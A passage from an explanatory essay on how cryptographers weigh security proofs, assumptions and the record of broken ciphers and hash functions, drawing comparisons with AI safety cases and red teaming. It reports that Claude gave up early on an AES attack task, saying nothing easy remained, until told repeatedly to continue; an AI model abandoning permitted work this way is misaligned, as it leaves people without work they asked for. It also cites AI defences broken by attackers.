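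A definition also has to state what the attacker can see. For a block cipher such as AES, which encrypts data in blocks of fixed size, Rogaway lets the attacker obtain the encryption of any blocks they like. The attacker wins by telling the cipher apart from a random rearrangement of all possible blocks. Few real attackers have this much access, and few would be satisfied with only telling the two apart. Rogaway defends the definition by arguing that AES seems to meet it anyway, and that such a strong property makes it easy to prove other schemes secure. Herley's objection to needless precautions is weaker here because this precaution adds little burden.

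### A reduction with small numbers

Michael Rabin (1979) proved a reduction for a public-key scheme in *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization*. In a simplified version, the owner multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product, N. Anyone can square a number modulo N, which means squaring it and keeping only the remainder after dividing by N. To decrypt or sign a message, the owner has to find a square root modulo N, which is easy for someone who knows the primes. Rabin proved that anyone else who can find these square roots can also find the primes.

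Suppose we have a box that finds square roots modulo 77. We don't need to know how it works. We pick a number at random, say 9, and square it to get 81, which leaves remainder 4 when divided by 77. We then give the box only the 4. It returns one of the four numbers below 77 whose squares leave remainder 4, which are 2, 9, 68 and 75. We take the difference between that number and 9, and compute the greatest common divisor (gcd) of the difference and 77.

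| Root the box returns | Difference from 9 | gcd with 77 | What we learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 77 = 7 × 11 |
| 9 | 0 | 77 | nothing |
| 68 | 59 | 1 | nothing |
| 75 | 66 | 11 | 77 = 7 × 11 |

This works because 9 and the returned root r have the same square modulo 77, so 9^2 − r^2 = (9 − r)(9 + r) is a multiple of 77. With r = 2, the product is 7 × 11. Whenever neither bracket is a multiple of 77, one is divisible by 7 and the other by 11, so the gcd of either bracket with 77 is one of those factors. Computing a gcd is fast even for numbers with thousands of digits.

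How the box chooses its answers does not affect our chance of getting the factors, because its only input is 4, which it would also have received if we had started from 2, 68 or 75. Each try therefore succeeds with probability 1/2, and the chance of ten failures in a row is 1 in 1,024.

Rabin also considered a box that finds a root for only one square in a thousand. We can still factor N by giving the box new squares until it succeeds, which takes about 2,000 times as long as running it once. This matters because if signatures were easy to forge for even 1% of messages, a criminal could have a computer search for a payment order among them. Rabin noted that nobody had a comparable proof for RSA, the best-known public-key scheme. Breaking RSA was no harder than factoring, and might be easier.

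The reduction applies to any method of breaking Rabin's scheme, including one nobody has thought of yet, whereas a red team's failed attacks test only the methods the team has. A new way of finding the square roots used in the scheme would also be a new way of factoring. That leaves open whether anyone can factor large numbers quickly, which people can study without knowing anything about the scheme.

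However, Goldwasser and Micali pointed out that the theorem applies only if the box works on the squares of randomly chosen numbers. Suppose it could decrypt only English sentences. If we started from a sentence, the box would return the same sentence, so the difference would be zero and would not help us factor N. If we started from a random number, the other roots of its square would almost certainly not be sentences, so the box would return nothing useful. An attacker might therefore be able to read every English message without being able to factor N.

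Like the box, the owner can find square roots, so anyone who persuaded the owner to return roots of numbers of their choice could factor N by the steps above. Rabin's signer guards against this by adding a random suffix to each message and scrambling the result, so that an outsider cannot control which number the signer works on. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest later built this kind of access into the definition of a secure signature. Their attacker may obtain signatures on any messages, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures, and wins by forging a signature on any other message.

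To protect messages of every kind, Goldwasser and Micali encrypt one bit at a time. With N = 77, the owner could also publish the number 6, which is not a square modulo 7 or modulo 11. The sender encrypts a 0 by squaring a random number modulo 77, and a 1 by also multiplying the result by 6. If the random number is 9, a 0 becomes 4 and a 1 becomes 24. The owner then finds the remainder after dividing by 7. The squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4, so 4 means 0, while 24 leaves remainder 3 and means 1. The scheme's security rests on the assumption that, for large N, outsiders cannot tell the two kinds of number apart, which is similar to the clue that the poker scheme had leaked.

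Their proof shows how to turn an attack on long messages into an attack on a single bit. Suppose an attacker can tell apart two messages of 1,000 bits with an advantage of 0.1. We can change the first message into the second one bit at a time, in at most 1,000 steps. Over all the steps, the attacker's chance of answering 1 changes by 0.1, so at some step it changes by at least 0.0001. The messages before and after that step differ in one bit, so we can use the attacker to recognise squares slightly better than by guessing, which the assumption rules out.

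### How much security a proof delivers

The attacker in this argument started with an advantage of 0.1, but the proof yields an advantage of only 0.0001 against the underlying problem. Most reductions lose some advantage in this way, and the size of the loss determines how much security the proof guarantees.

Suppose a cryptographer proves that anyone who breaks a scheme in T operations can solve the underlying problem in 2^30 × T operations. If solving the problem takes at least 2^128 operations, then 2^30 × T must be at least 2^128, so T is at least 2^98. The proof turns a 128-bit assumption into a 98-bit guarantee. At the Bitcoin network's speed in October 2026, 2^98 operations would take only about nine years.

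The scheme may still be as hard to break as the underlying problem, but the proof only rules out attacks that take fewer than about 2^98 operations. A user who wants a guaranteed 128 bits of security has to start from a 158-bit problem, which means longer keys and slower encryption. Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, therefore argues that cryptographers should work on reductions that lose less security.

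The first proofs showed only that an attacker's work would grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the key, and engineers could not use that result to choose a key length. Rogaway recalls that this language alienated practitioners, and that theorists and practitioners went to separate conferences. He and Bellare promoted what they call concrete security, in which a theorem relates an attacker's time and data to a specific chance of success.

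Bellare gives the example of CBC-MAC, which uses a block cipher to compute a short tag that shows whether anyone has altered a message. If an attacker has seen q tagged messages of up to n blocks each, the chance of forging a tag for a new message is at most

ε + (3q^2n^2 + 1)/2^l

where l is the cipher's block length in bits, and ε is the attacker's advantage in telling the cipher apart from a random function. Suppose that each message has 16 blocks. With an older cipher such as DES, which has 64-bit blocks, the second term is about 1 in 24,000 after a million messages. After 160 million messages it exceeds 1, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything. With the 128-bit blocks of AES, the term is still below one in 10^19 at that point.

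Bellare compares this result with a known attack that breaks CBC-MAC after about 2^(l/2) messages. The proof rules out success with many fewer messages, so together they show roughly when a user should change the key. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 2000) similarly matches proofs with attacks for two of the most popular ways of encrypting with a block cipher.

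Proofs have also protected users against attacks that the designers did not foresee. After Daniel Bleichenbacher found an attack on a widely used standard for RSA encryption, the company behind the standard adopted OAEP, a method for which Bellare and Rogaway had published a proof. According to Bellare, Bleichenbacher's attacks do not work on OAEP, although its designers had not thought of them. Their proof assumed a hash function with truly random outputs, which no real hash function has, and other cryptographers later had to repair a gap in the proof. As Barthe (2026) notes in *Formalization of Security*, security arguments can contain subtle flaws, so researchers now often check them with proof assistants, which are programs that verify each logical step.

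Bellare considers the usual name for this approach, "provable security", somewhat misleading, because the proofs show only that a scheme is secure if something else is. He sometimes calls the approach "reductionist security" instead.

### What makes an assumption worth having

A reduction is of little use if its assumption is no easier to judge than the scheme itself. In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, Naor imagines a cryptographer, Alice, who has designed a new signature scheme. Her colleague Bob asks what it assumes, and she replies that even someone who has seen many signatures would find it hard to produce another. Bob wonders whether this is any weaker than assuming that the scheme is secure. If it isn't, Bob learns nothing from a proof based on it, even though the proof is valid.

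Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) argue in *Cryptographic Assumptions* that assumptions should be independent of the schemes that rely on them. They were responding to a sharp increase in new assumptions, which were often complex to define and sometimes hard to separate from the schemes. Koblitz and Menezes (2010) had complained in *The brave new world of bodacious assumptions in cryptography* that newcomers expect security proofs to rest on a few natural, well-studied problems, but instead find a wide variety of strange ones. Knowing that a scheme has a security proof is therefore of little use without knowing what the proof assumes.

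Naor proposes judging an assumption by how easily someone could show it to be false. He first states the assumption with numbers, so that "factoring is hard" becomes the claim that no algorithm running for at most t steps can factor a random product of two n-bit primes with probability greater than ε. He then asks whether one could publish a challenge that people could solve if the assumption were false, and how much work checking a solution would take.

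| Assumption | How someone could refute it | Naor's category |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring: nobody can find the primes | Solve a short public challenge by giving two primes, which anyone can check | Efficiently falsifiable |
| RSA: nobody can find certain roots modulo N | Solve one item from a long published list | Falsifiable |
| Difference RSA: nobody can find a new pair of numbers whose powers differ by a given amount, even after seeing many such pairs | Hand over a program, which the checker has to run | Somewhat falsifiable |
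| Knowledge of exponent: any program that outputs a certain pair of numbers must "know" the secret linking them | No known test | None of these |

Even the factoring challenge needs careful design. Suppose one number in a million is easy to factor and ε is smaller than one in a million. The assumption is then false, but a challenge with a single random number would almost never reveal this. Naor's challenge instead uses a short rule to define a collection of numbers large enough that it probably contains an easy one, and lets the solver factor any number in the collection.

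The knowledge-of-exponent assumption is hard to refute for a different reason. A critic can produce a program that outputs suitable pairs, but must then show that no method could extract the secret from it, and failing to find a method doesn't show that none exists. The unfalsifiable warnings Herley describes have a similar defect.

In Naor's terms, a reduction is interesting when it replaces a claim that is hard to refute with one that is easy to refute. The claim that nobody can forge a signature is hard to test directly, because the attacker may ask for signatures on messages of their choice, and a fixed challenge published in advance can't allow for that. But if a proof shows that forging signatures would let someone factor a number N, the designer can publish N and wait to see whether anyone factors it.

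Someone with far more computing power than the limit t allows might factor the published number by brute force. That would show that t was too low for real attackers, but it would not refute the assumption as stated. The attack budget in an AI safety case also needs to be checked against what real attackers can spend, because a red team may correctly report that attackers with $30,000 would fail when real attackers have more.

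### What still rests on failed attacks

None of this proves that factoring is hard. Goldwasser and Micali explain that they had to assume hardness because complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, could not supply the proofs they needed. They chose problems in number theory that had resisted mathematicians for centuries. The evidence is still that many people have looked for a fast way to factor on ordinary computers and failed to find one.

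Reductions help even less with the most common ciphers. Naor wrote that AES and DES did not seem to yield any assumption simpler than "this scheme is secure". Ciphers built on factoring can rest on a simpler assumption, but they are several orders of magnitude slower, so people use AES and rely on the record of failed attacks. They rely on the same kind of record for SHA-2, the family of hash functions that includes SHA-256. Bellare calls the design of good primitives "more an art than a science" and claims only that building schemes from them can become a science.

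Cryptography still gained a lot from reductions. Bellare observed in 1999 that many schemes had been broken even though their underlying primitives had not. For example, one insecure scheme uses a block cipher to encrypt each block of a message separately with the same key. Equal blocks stay equal after encryption, so the pattern leaks information even if the cipher is perfect. A proof that the scheme is as secure as its cipher rules out mistakes of this kind, so cryptanalysts can concentrate on the cipher.

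The earlier Bayesian calculation shows how much this concentration helps. Suppose there are ten schemes, each with a 50% chance of being breakable, and thirty independent teams, each with a 60% chance of finding a break if one exists. If three teams attack each scheme and all fail, each scheme still has a 6% chance of being breakable, and the chance that at least one of the ten is breakable is about 46%. Now suppose all ten schemes have tight reductions to one problem, which also has a 50% chance of being breakable at the start. All thirty teams can attack that problem, and if they all fail, the chance that it is breakable falls to about one in a trillion.

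That last figure is far too optimistic, because real teams share blind spots. With the blind spots in the earlier example, the probability would stay near 17%. But a simple public problem can attract people with different training. Number theorists who have never heard of a particular signature scheme may still work on factoring. Naor concedes that his categories ignore the history of attempts to break an assumption, which he calls a major reason for adopting one. A published challenge lets people start building such a history for a new assumption.

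A break of such a problem is also easy to recognise. If someone produces the two primes behind a published number, anyone can check them by multiplying, without having to agree on how severe the break is. Developers have no such test for jailbreaks. A thief who found a way to factor large numbers might keep it secret, but many honest researchers are looking for one too and would gain from publishing it.

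Relying on a few problems means that many schemes can fail together. If someone finds a fast way to factor, every scheme whose security depends on factoring being hard becomes insecure at once, even if its proof is correct. Users can at least learn from the reductions, in advance, which schemes they would have to replace.

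## How have ciphers and hash functions that were thought secure fared?

Cryptographic primitives that people trusted because attackers had failed to break them have often been broken later. The table lists eight examples. A practical break here means an attack that someone carried out, or could have carried out with affordable equipment.

| Scheme | Published | First serious public warning | Practical break | Withdrawal from use |
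|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES (cipher) | 1977 | 1977 | 1997 | 2005 |
| Merkle-Hellman knapsack (public-key encryption) | 1978 | 1980 | 1982 | Never widely used |
| RC4 (cipher) | Designed in 1987, leaked in 1994 | 1995 | 2001 for Wi-Fi, 2013 to 2015 for the web | 2015 for the web |
| A5/1 (cipher for mobile calls) | Designed in secret in 1987, fully known by 1999 | 1994 | 2009 | Still in use on some older networks |
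| MD5 (hash function) | 1992 | 1996 | 2004 | No single date; some products still used it in 2024 |
| SHA-1 (hash function) | 1995 | 2005 | 2017 | 2017 for new website certificates, 2030 for NIST's remaining uses |
| TEA1 (cipher for emergency radios) | Designed in secret in the 1990s | None | 2023 | Still in use at the time of the break |
| GEA-1 (cipher for mobile data) | Designed in secret in 1998 | 2011 | 2021 | Barred from new phones in 2013, but some still had it in 2021 |

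The time between the first warning and the first practical break ranges from zero for TEA1 to 20 years for DES, with a median of nine years. MD5 and SHA-1 have the best-documented histories, and people kept using both long after the first practical break.

### MD5: from a warning to a forged Microsoft update

Ron Rivest published the hash function MD5 in 1992. Its fingerprints have 128 bits, so finding a collision (two files with the same fingerprint) should take about 2^64 evaluations. In 1996 the cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found a collision in MD5's main component, though not in the whole function, and advised designers to switch to another hash function. Many did not, since nobody could yet produce a collision in the whole function.

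Xiaoyun Wang, Hongbo Yu and colleagues produced the first such pair in 2004, two messages of 128 bytes each. By 2009, finding such a collision took less than a second on one core of a PC, according to *Short Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5*. But the two messages could differ only in a short stretch of random-looking bytes, which is of little use to a forger who wants one document to name an honest person and the other to name himself. In 2006, Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger removed this restriction with a "chosen-prefix" collision, in which the attacker picks two different beginnings and can still make the fingerprints match.

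Such a collision threatens the system browsers use to check that a website, such as a bank's, is real. Companies called certificate authorities check who owns a site and sign a certificate to confirm it. They sign the certificate's fingerprint, so the signature is equally valid for any other certificate with the same fingerprint. Researchers described a theoretical attack on these authorities in 2007. In December 2008, Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues reported in *MD5 Considered Harmful Today* that they had carried it out and created a forged authority that all major browsers trusted. They could have used it to impersonate secure websites.

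Finney (2008) noted in a mailing-list summary that the computation ran on 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. By then MD5 had been broken for four years, but the team found six authorities still using it. About 9,000 of the 30,000 certificates they collected had MD5 signatures, and one authority, RapidSSL, had issued 97% of those.

MD5 remained in use even after this demonstration. In May 2012 researchers discovered Flame, spy malware that spread by posing as a Windows security update. Microsoft knew about MD5's weaknesses and had put great effort into replacing it, but its systems would still sign one kind of certificate with MD5, and Flame's makers exploited this. They used a previously unknown variant rather than the published method Stevens had expected to find, according to CWI, the Dutch research institute where he worked. eWeek's *Flame Malware's Forged Certificate Suggests Nation-State Effort*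 reports that he thought it reasonable to assume they had been developing the variant before his own method came out in June 2009.

In 2024, twenty years after the first MD5 collision, researchers used MD5 collisions to defeat RADIUS, a protocol that many organisations use to check network logins.

### SHA-1: twelve years between theory and collision

The NSA designed SHA-1, which became a US standard in 1995. Because its fingerprints are 160 bits long, finding a collision should take about 2^80 evaluations. In 2005, Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Yu described an attack that would take about 2^69, or about 2,000 times fewer. Cryptographers considered SHA-1 broken because the attack was faster than brute force, but it was still safe in practice because the attack required more computation than anyone could carry out.

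NIST responded within about a year. According to its policy page (NIST, 2022), it told federal agencies in March 2006 to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures as soon as practical, and to use SHA-2 after 2010. In 2012 it again told them to stop, and in 2015 it repeated the 2012 wording. Much of industry kept using SHA-1 throughout. A key reason, according to *The First Collision for Full SHA-1*, was that an actual collision had seemed impractical for eleven years.

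In 2012 Schneier published an estimate by Jesse Walker, a cryptographer at Intel, that a SHA-1 collision would cost about $700,000 in 2015, $173,000 in 2018 and $43,000 in 2021. Schneier concluded that organised criminals could afford one by 2018. Certificate authorities stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates on 1 January 2017, according to SecurityWeek. The first collision, two PDF files with different contents and the same SHA-1 hash, came out the following month.

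Three years later, Leurent and Peyrin, in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, produced a chosen-prefix collision, the more dangerous kind, which had made the forged authority possible. They rented 900 graphics cards for two months for $75,000 and estimated that a repeat would cost $45,000. A plain collision would cost $11,000, about a quarter of what Walker had forecast for 2021. The price had fallen because better methods had cut the work from 2^69 evaluations to about 2^61 and hardware had become cheaper. To demonstrate the attack, they created a pair of keys for PGP, a system for encrypting and signing email. If someone vouched for the attacker's key, the attacker could transfer the endorsement to a key in the victim's name.

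At that point an older version of GnuPG, a popular PGP program, still used SHA-1 by default to certify identities. Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to their code, also used SHA-1, as did signatures that protect internet domain names. NIST plans to end the remaining uses of SHA-1 by 31 December 2030, twenty-five years after the theoretical attack and nearly fourteen after the first collision.

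In both histories, people cited the practical difficulty of an attack as a reason to wait, and in both that difficulty disappeared. Users had more than a decade to replace SHA-1 after the theoretical attack appeared, but those who waited for proof of harm were still using it when an attack cost less than a car.

### Short keys, a prize and secret designs

DES failed because its 56-bit keys were too short, a weakness that was visible from the day the US government adopted it. In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. Volunteers pooling their computers found one in 1997. A year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in 56 hours. The design itself, which IBM had produced with advice from the NSA, held up well. The best mathematical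 attack of the early 1990s needed about 2^43 blocks of known text with their encryptions, so trying every key remained the practical attack.

The cipher RC4 shows that a replacement can be worse than the scheme it replaces. Rivest designed it in 1987, and his company kept it secret until someone posted it online in 1994. In 2001, researchers found a flaw that let eavesdroppers recover the key in WEP, the protection then built into Wi-Fi. Websites, which used RC4 differently, kept using it, and in 2011 many more switched to it to avoid a new attack on the usual way of using other ciphers. In 2013, when about half of encrypted web traffic relied on RC4, another team showed that it leaked text that a browser sent many times, such as login cookies. The internet's standards body banned it from web encryption in 2015.

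Ralph Merkle and Hellman based one of the first public-key schemes on the knapsack problem, in which one must find the items on a list that add up to a given weight. Merkle was confident enough to offer $100 to anyone who broke the basic version. Shamir won the money in 1982. Merkle then offered $1,000 for a strengthened version, which Ernest Brickell broke in 1984. The knapsack problem is hard in general, but the scheme used only special cases of it, and those turned out to be easy.

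The other three ciphers in the table had secret designs. A5/1 protected calls on GSM, a second-generation mobile phone standard. Its outline leaked in 1994, and outsiders had reconstructed the whole design by 1999. In 2009, a group led by Karsten Nohl began publishing tables that made eavesdropping cheap.

The cipher GEA-1 protected early mobile internet traffic with a 64-bit key. In 2021, Beierle, Derbez and colleagues obtained and analysed the design and found it gave only 40 bits of security. They generated a million random variants of the component responsible and none came close to being as weak, so the weakness was almost certainly deliberate. ETSI, the European standards body behind the cipher, said its designers had followed the export rules of the time, which limited the strength of encryption.

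TEA1, a cipher in the TETRA radio system used by emergency services and infrastructure operators, was weaker still. In 2023 the Dutch firm Midnight Blue reported that TEA1 shrinks its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it. A processor testing a billion keys a second could try them all in about four seconds. Users of GEA-1 and TEA1 had been told the length of the key, but they could infer almost nothing from it about the protection they were getting.

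### How often do schemes fail?

The table includes only schemes that failed, so it cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. A fairer count starts with a list of schemes drawn up before anyone knew which would fail. NIST created such a list in 2017 when it accepted 69 submissions to a competition for post-quantum cryptography, meaning public-key schemes intended to resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

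The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein followed up on all 69 submissions in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023). He counts a submission as broken if its smallest proposed version is now known to be easier to break than AES-128, the minimum strength NIST asked for.

| Group of submissions | Share known to be broken by 2023 |
|---|---|
| All 69 | 48% |
| The 48 that nobody had broken by the end of the first round | 25% |
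| Those that NIST selected for the second round | 36% |

The first two rows imply that attackers broke 21 submissions in the first round, which lasted just over a year, and another 12 in the next four years. In about a year of public attack, specialists therefore found 21 of the 33 breaks known by 2023, or 64%, which is close to the 60% detection rate that the earlier Bayesian example assumed for a red team. The true rate is lower if some of the other 36 submissions have undiscovered breaks, and Bernstein warns that the actual failure rates could be much higher than the known ones.

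Oddly, the schemes NIST picked did worse than those that had merely survived. One explanation is that cryptanalysts lose interest in a scheme once it is out of the running, so some of the rejected ones may have equally serious weaknesses that nobody has looked for. Another is that NIST also cared about speed and size, which favours designs with smaller security margins. Bernstein had entered several schemes himself and has often criticised NIST's choices, but readers can check each break on his list against the published attacks.

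His counting rule can overstate failures, because it counts a team's scheme as broken when only an ambitious small version fails, even if the team also offered safer large ones. It also treats a scheme that misses its target by a few bits the same as one that collapses. But the rule can understate failures too, because it covers only published attacks.

Finalists in older competitions have fared much better. NIST's cipher competition, held from 1997 to 2000, produced AES, and its hash function competition, held from 2007 to 2012, produced SHA-3. Each had five finalists, and nobody has found an attack that threatens the full version of any of the ten. But ten is a small sample. If each finalist had a one in four chance of failing by now, there would still be about a one in eighteen chance that none had failed. The finalists also share design ideas, so one new method could defeat several at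 once.

Differences between the two kinds of scheme help explain the gap. A public-key scheme needs a problem that is hard for everyone except the owner of the key, like finding the square roots in Rabin's scheme. Green (2026), in *some notes about anthropics new results*, points out that people have found only a handful of these problems, and that too few researchers have studied them to be sure that no good attacks remain. Designers of ciphers and hash functions can make their schemes as messy as they like. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, adds that such a design has no mathematical structure for an attacker to exploit. But messiness doesn't guarantee security, since MD5 and SHA-1 were also messy and were still broken.

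For a new public-key scheme from an expert team, a starting probability of about one half that it will be broken seems reasonable, falling to about a quarter after a year of open attack. The probability should be far lower for a cipher that has survived a long public competition. Both figures are well below the share of AI defences that attackers wholly or substantially broke, which was 31 of 34. The comparison is uneven, though, because researchers chose those defences as targets, while Bernstein counted every entry.

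### AES, SHA-2 and the security margin

AES scrambles each block of data by repeating a step called a round. AES-128 has ten rounds, and cryptanalysts usually measure its security margin by how many more rounds it has than their attacks can break.

The best attacks on AES-128 that clearly beat trying every key reach seven of its ten rounds, which leaves a margin of three. Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, report that the best seven-round attack took 2^116 operations in 2010 and 2^99 in 2013, with no further improvement for thirteen years. In July 2026 they announced an attack that takes between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 operations, depending on how one counts, which makes it 200 to 800 times faster than the 2013 attack. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, found the new attack almost entirely on its own.

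The full cipher is as strong as before, and the best attack still saves only about two bits. Even the seven-round attack is impractical, because the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2^105 blocks of the attacker's choosing. A machine encrypting a billion blocks a second would need more than a quadrillion years. The number of operations alone would be misleading, because the Bitcoin network's machines could get through 2^90 operations in about two weeks if they could run AES as fast as they compute hashes.

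Mythos found the attack in about a week, at a computing cost of roughly $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Two researchers spent nearly a month checking it, because nobody can run an attack of this size to test it. Green calls the result a modest improvement on the 2013 work. Aumasson thinks it may matter more that Mythos found no stronger attack.

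That failure is informative only if Mythos is good at finding attacks, and its other results suggest that it is. LEA, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 of them needed 2^98 pairs of texts and 2^86 operations. Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2^30 texts and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, though the remaining 11 rounds still protect LEA. Mythos made a much smaller improvement on AES, where it reduced the work needed for a seven-round attack by a factor of a few hundred. The difference is some evidence that AES's long public scrutiny had already turned up most of what there was to find. It is weaker evidence about the full cipher, because Anthropic's researchers directed Mythos at seven rounds rather than all ten.

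SHA-2 has survived despite more suspicion. The NSA designed it along similar lines to SHA-1, which was also the agency's work, and after the 2005 attack on SHA-1 many cryptographers expected SHA-2 to be broken next. NIST started the SHA-3 competition partly so that a replacement would be ready. The expected attack hasn't come, though in 2024 researchers produced a collision for a version of SHA-256 with 31 of its 64 steps. NIST said in 2015 that nobody needed to move from SHA-2 to SHA-3, and its policy still approves SHA-2 for every use of a hash function.

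Extra rounds make a cipher or hash function slower, and cryptographers disagree about how large a security margin to keep. In 2019 Aumasson proposed cutting AES-128 from ten rounds to nine and SHA-3 from 24 to ten, arguing that attacks on well-studied designs had almost stopped advancing. Seven years later, AES-128 would still have two rounds to spare under his proposal. Someone who gives more weight to the history of SHA-1 might prefer to keep the current margin of three.

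### What separates the survivors from the failures

Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should not depend on keeping its method secret. AES fits this advice, but the designs of A5/1, GEA-1 and TEA1 were kept secret, and outsiders broke all three ciphers once they had the designs. For more than twenty years, secrecy hid weaknesses in GEA-1 and TEA1 that specialists would probably have found in months.

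Yet MD5, SHA-1 and the knapsack scheme were public, and they were broken too. The NSA designed SHA-2 in secret and explained little about its choices, though it did publish the result. Midnight Blue also examined TEA2, a cipher related to TEA1 and meant for European emergency services, and found no comparable weakness, although ETSI had kept it just as secret. A secret cipher can therefore be strong, but its users have no good way to find out. Publishing a cipher lets outsiders try to break it, which provides evidence about its strength, but that evidence is only as good as their attempts.

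People attack well-known schemes when they have something to gain. Merkle's prizes were small, but a break of AES would make a cryptanalyst famous. Cryptanalysts had also spent about forty years trying to break elliptic curves, the basis of most public-key cryptography in use. Bernstein (2025), in *Is elliptic-curve cryptography safe?*, observed that elliptic curves inspired more confidence than the alternatives because they had kept their security level much better. Thirteen months later, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that the most widely used curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

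A strong reputation can also discourage the attacks that are supposed to justify it. When Anthropic's researchers first asked for a better attack on AES, Claude gave up early, on the grounds that "there's nothing easy to find". It made progress only after they told it several times to keep the target and look for something new. Human cryptanalysts with careers to think about have the same reason to choose easier targets, so the number of years a cipher has survived may overstate how much effort has gone into breaking it. AI models that can attempt an attack for $100,000 could change that. Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, reports that the developers of CryptanalysisBench, a test of how well models break ciphers, expect AI attacks may soon match the published state of the art and in places exceed it.

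A wide margin gives some protection against better attacks, but only if attacks improve gradually, because the margin is measured against known methods and a new method can eliminate it all at once. At the start of 2005, the best published collision attack on SHA-1 reached 53 of its 80 steps. That left 34% of the function untouched, slightly more than the 30% of AES-128 that is untouched today. Within weeks, Wang, Yin and Yu announced an attack on all 80 steps. The AES margin deserves more trust than SHA-1's did, mainly because the seven-round record has stood since 2010 despite repeated attempts to extend it, whereas attacks on SHA-1's relatives had been improving quickly in the months before the full attack.

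Careful users of DES, MD5 and SHA-1 had time to switch because they were warned gradually. This is common for ciphers and hash functions, where new attacks usually break a few more rounds or reduce the work by a few more bits. Gradual warning is less dependable elsewhere. SIKE, a post-quantum scheme, had been in NIST's competition for five years when researchers broke it in about an hour on a single computer. Users of TEA1 had no public warning.

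Flame's makers also did not disclose their own method of forging MD5 certificates. The table's dates for practical breaks are therefore the latest possible dates, and the real date may be years earlier for a scheme that intelligence agencies wanted to break.

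## What happens when a security proof or its assumption fails?

A reduction supports the claim that if nobody can solve a certain problem within a certain budget, then nobody can win a certain game against the scheme. People who rely on that claim can still be harmed if the proof contains a mistake, the game leaves out something that real attackers can do, or somebody solves the problem. All three have happened to schemes that experts trusted.

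### Mistakes in the proof

OCB2 uses a block cipher to encrypt messages and detect tampering. Rogaway published it with a security proof in 2004, and it became part of an international standard in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found that an attacker who could get one suitable message encrypted could forge another that the receiver would accept. According to the theorem, the chance of such a forgery was close to zero, but the forgery always worked. Other cryptographers soon extended the attack to reading encrypted messages.

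The flaw was in OCB2's design and proof, not in the underlying cipher. Rogaway had built OCB2 from a component with two variants, which was secure only if nobody used both variants in the same position. The proof assumed that OCB2 always met this condition, but decrypting a forged message could violate it. A small change to the handling of the last block repairs the scheme, and a correct proof covers the repaired version. The mistake had remained in print for 14 years. The published proof may have delayed its discovery by giving cryptanalysts a reason to work on other schemes.

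OAEP, the RSA encryption method that resisted Bleichenbacher's attacks, had a faulty proof too, but nobody broke the scheme. Bellare and Rogaway published the scheme in 1994. In 2001 Victor Shoup pointed out that their proof covered only attackers who stop asking for decryptions once they receive the message they want to read, although real attackers can keep asking. Shoup also showed that no proof of the usual kind could close this gap using only the general property that Bellare and Rogaway assumed. Eiichiro Fujisaki and three colleagues then closed it for RSA by using a special feature of its arithmetic.

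The repaired proof gives a weaker guarantee because it runs the attacker twice and both runs must succeed. An attacker who succeeds once in a million tries therefore yields a method of breaking RSA that succeeds only about once in a trillion. Users who had chosen their key length based on the original theorem had less proven security than they thought, even though no attack had appeared.

The earlier calculation with ten schemes and thirty teams treated every proof as correct. Suppose each of the ten proofs has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of containing a mistake like the one in OCB2. The chance that at least one scheme is breakable is then about 18%, however hard the underlying problem is. Proof assistants can reduce that risk. But as Green warns in *some notes about anthropics new results*, a machine-checked proof depends heavily on how the theorem is formulated, which often takes a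 human expert to judge.

### Correct proofs about an incomplete model

In OAEP's security definition, an attacker who submits a badly formed message learns only that it is invalid. Real software rejects such messages at one of two stages, and may reveal which one through a different error message or a slightly slower reply. James Manger showed in 2001 that an attacker can use this leak to decrypt a message after about a thousand replies. The repaired theorem was true but did not cover the leak, so an attacker could still read messages from a system that implemented the standard carelessly.

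Physical devices also leak information through their timing and power use. Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that the time a computer takes to use a secret key can reveal the key, because some keys require more arithmetic than others. Three years later, he and two colleagues showed that the electric power a smart card draws can also reveal its key. In 2003, David Brumley and Dan Boneh recovered a web server's RSA key over a local network by timing its replies. These attacks don't contradict the theorems, which assume that attackers see only messages.

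Cryptographers responded by writing programs whose running time doesn't depend on the key, and by changing some of their security definitions to include attackers who see leaked information. They could do this because the old definitions listed what an attacker was allowed to see, so anyone could check what was missing. Claims about AI safeguards can also leave out a kind of attack. For example, a claim that a model's weights hold no knowledge of biological threats can be correct and still not cover users who supply that knowledge themselves, as in the case Casper and colleagues describe.

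A specification can also claim more security than its scheme provides. The specification of HAWK, a signature scheme entered in a NIST competition, claimed several extra protections, known as BUFF properties, and cited a 2024 analysis in support. Dao (2026), in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, refuted the claim for HAWK exactly as specified. The BUFF definitions let an attacker register a public key they chose, and HAWK's reference software hardly checks whether a key is valid. Dao did not need to solve the hard problem underlying HAWK. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* reports the same pattern in eight constructions, which failed without their underlying assumptions being broken.

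### The quarrel over provable security

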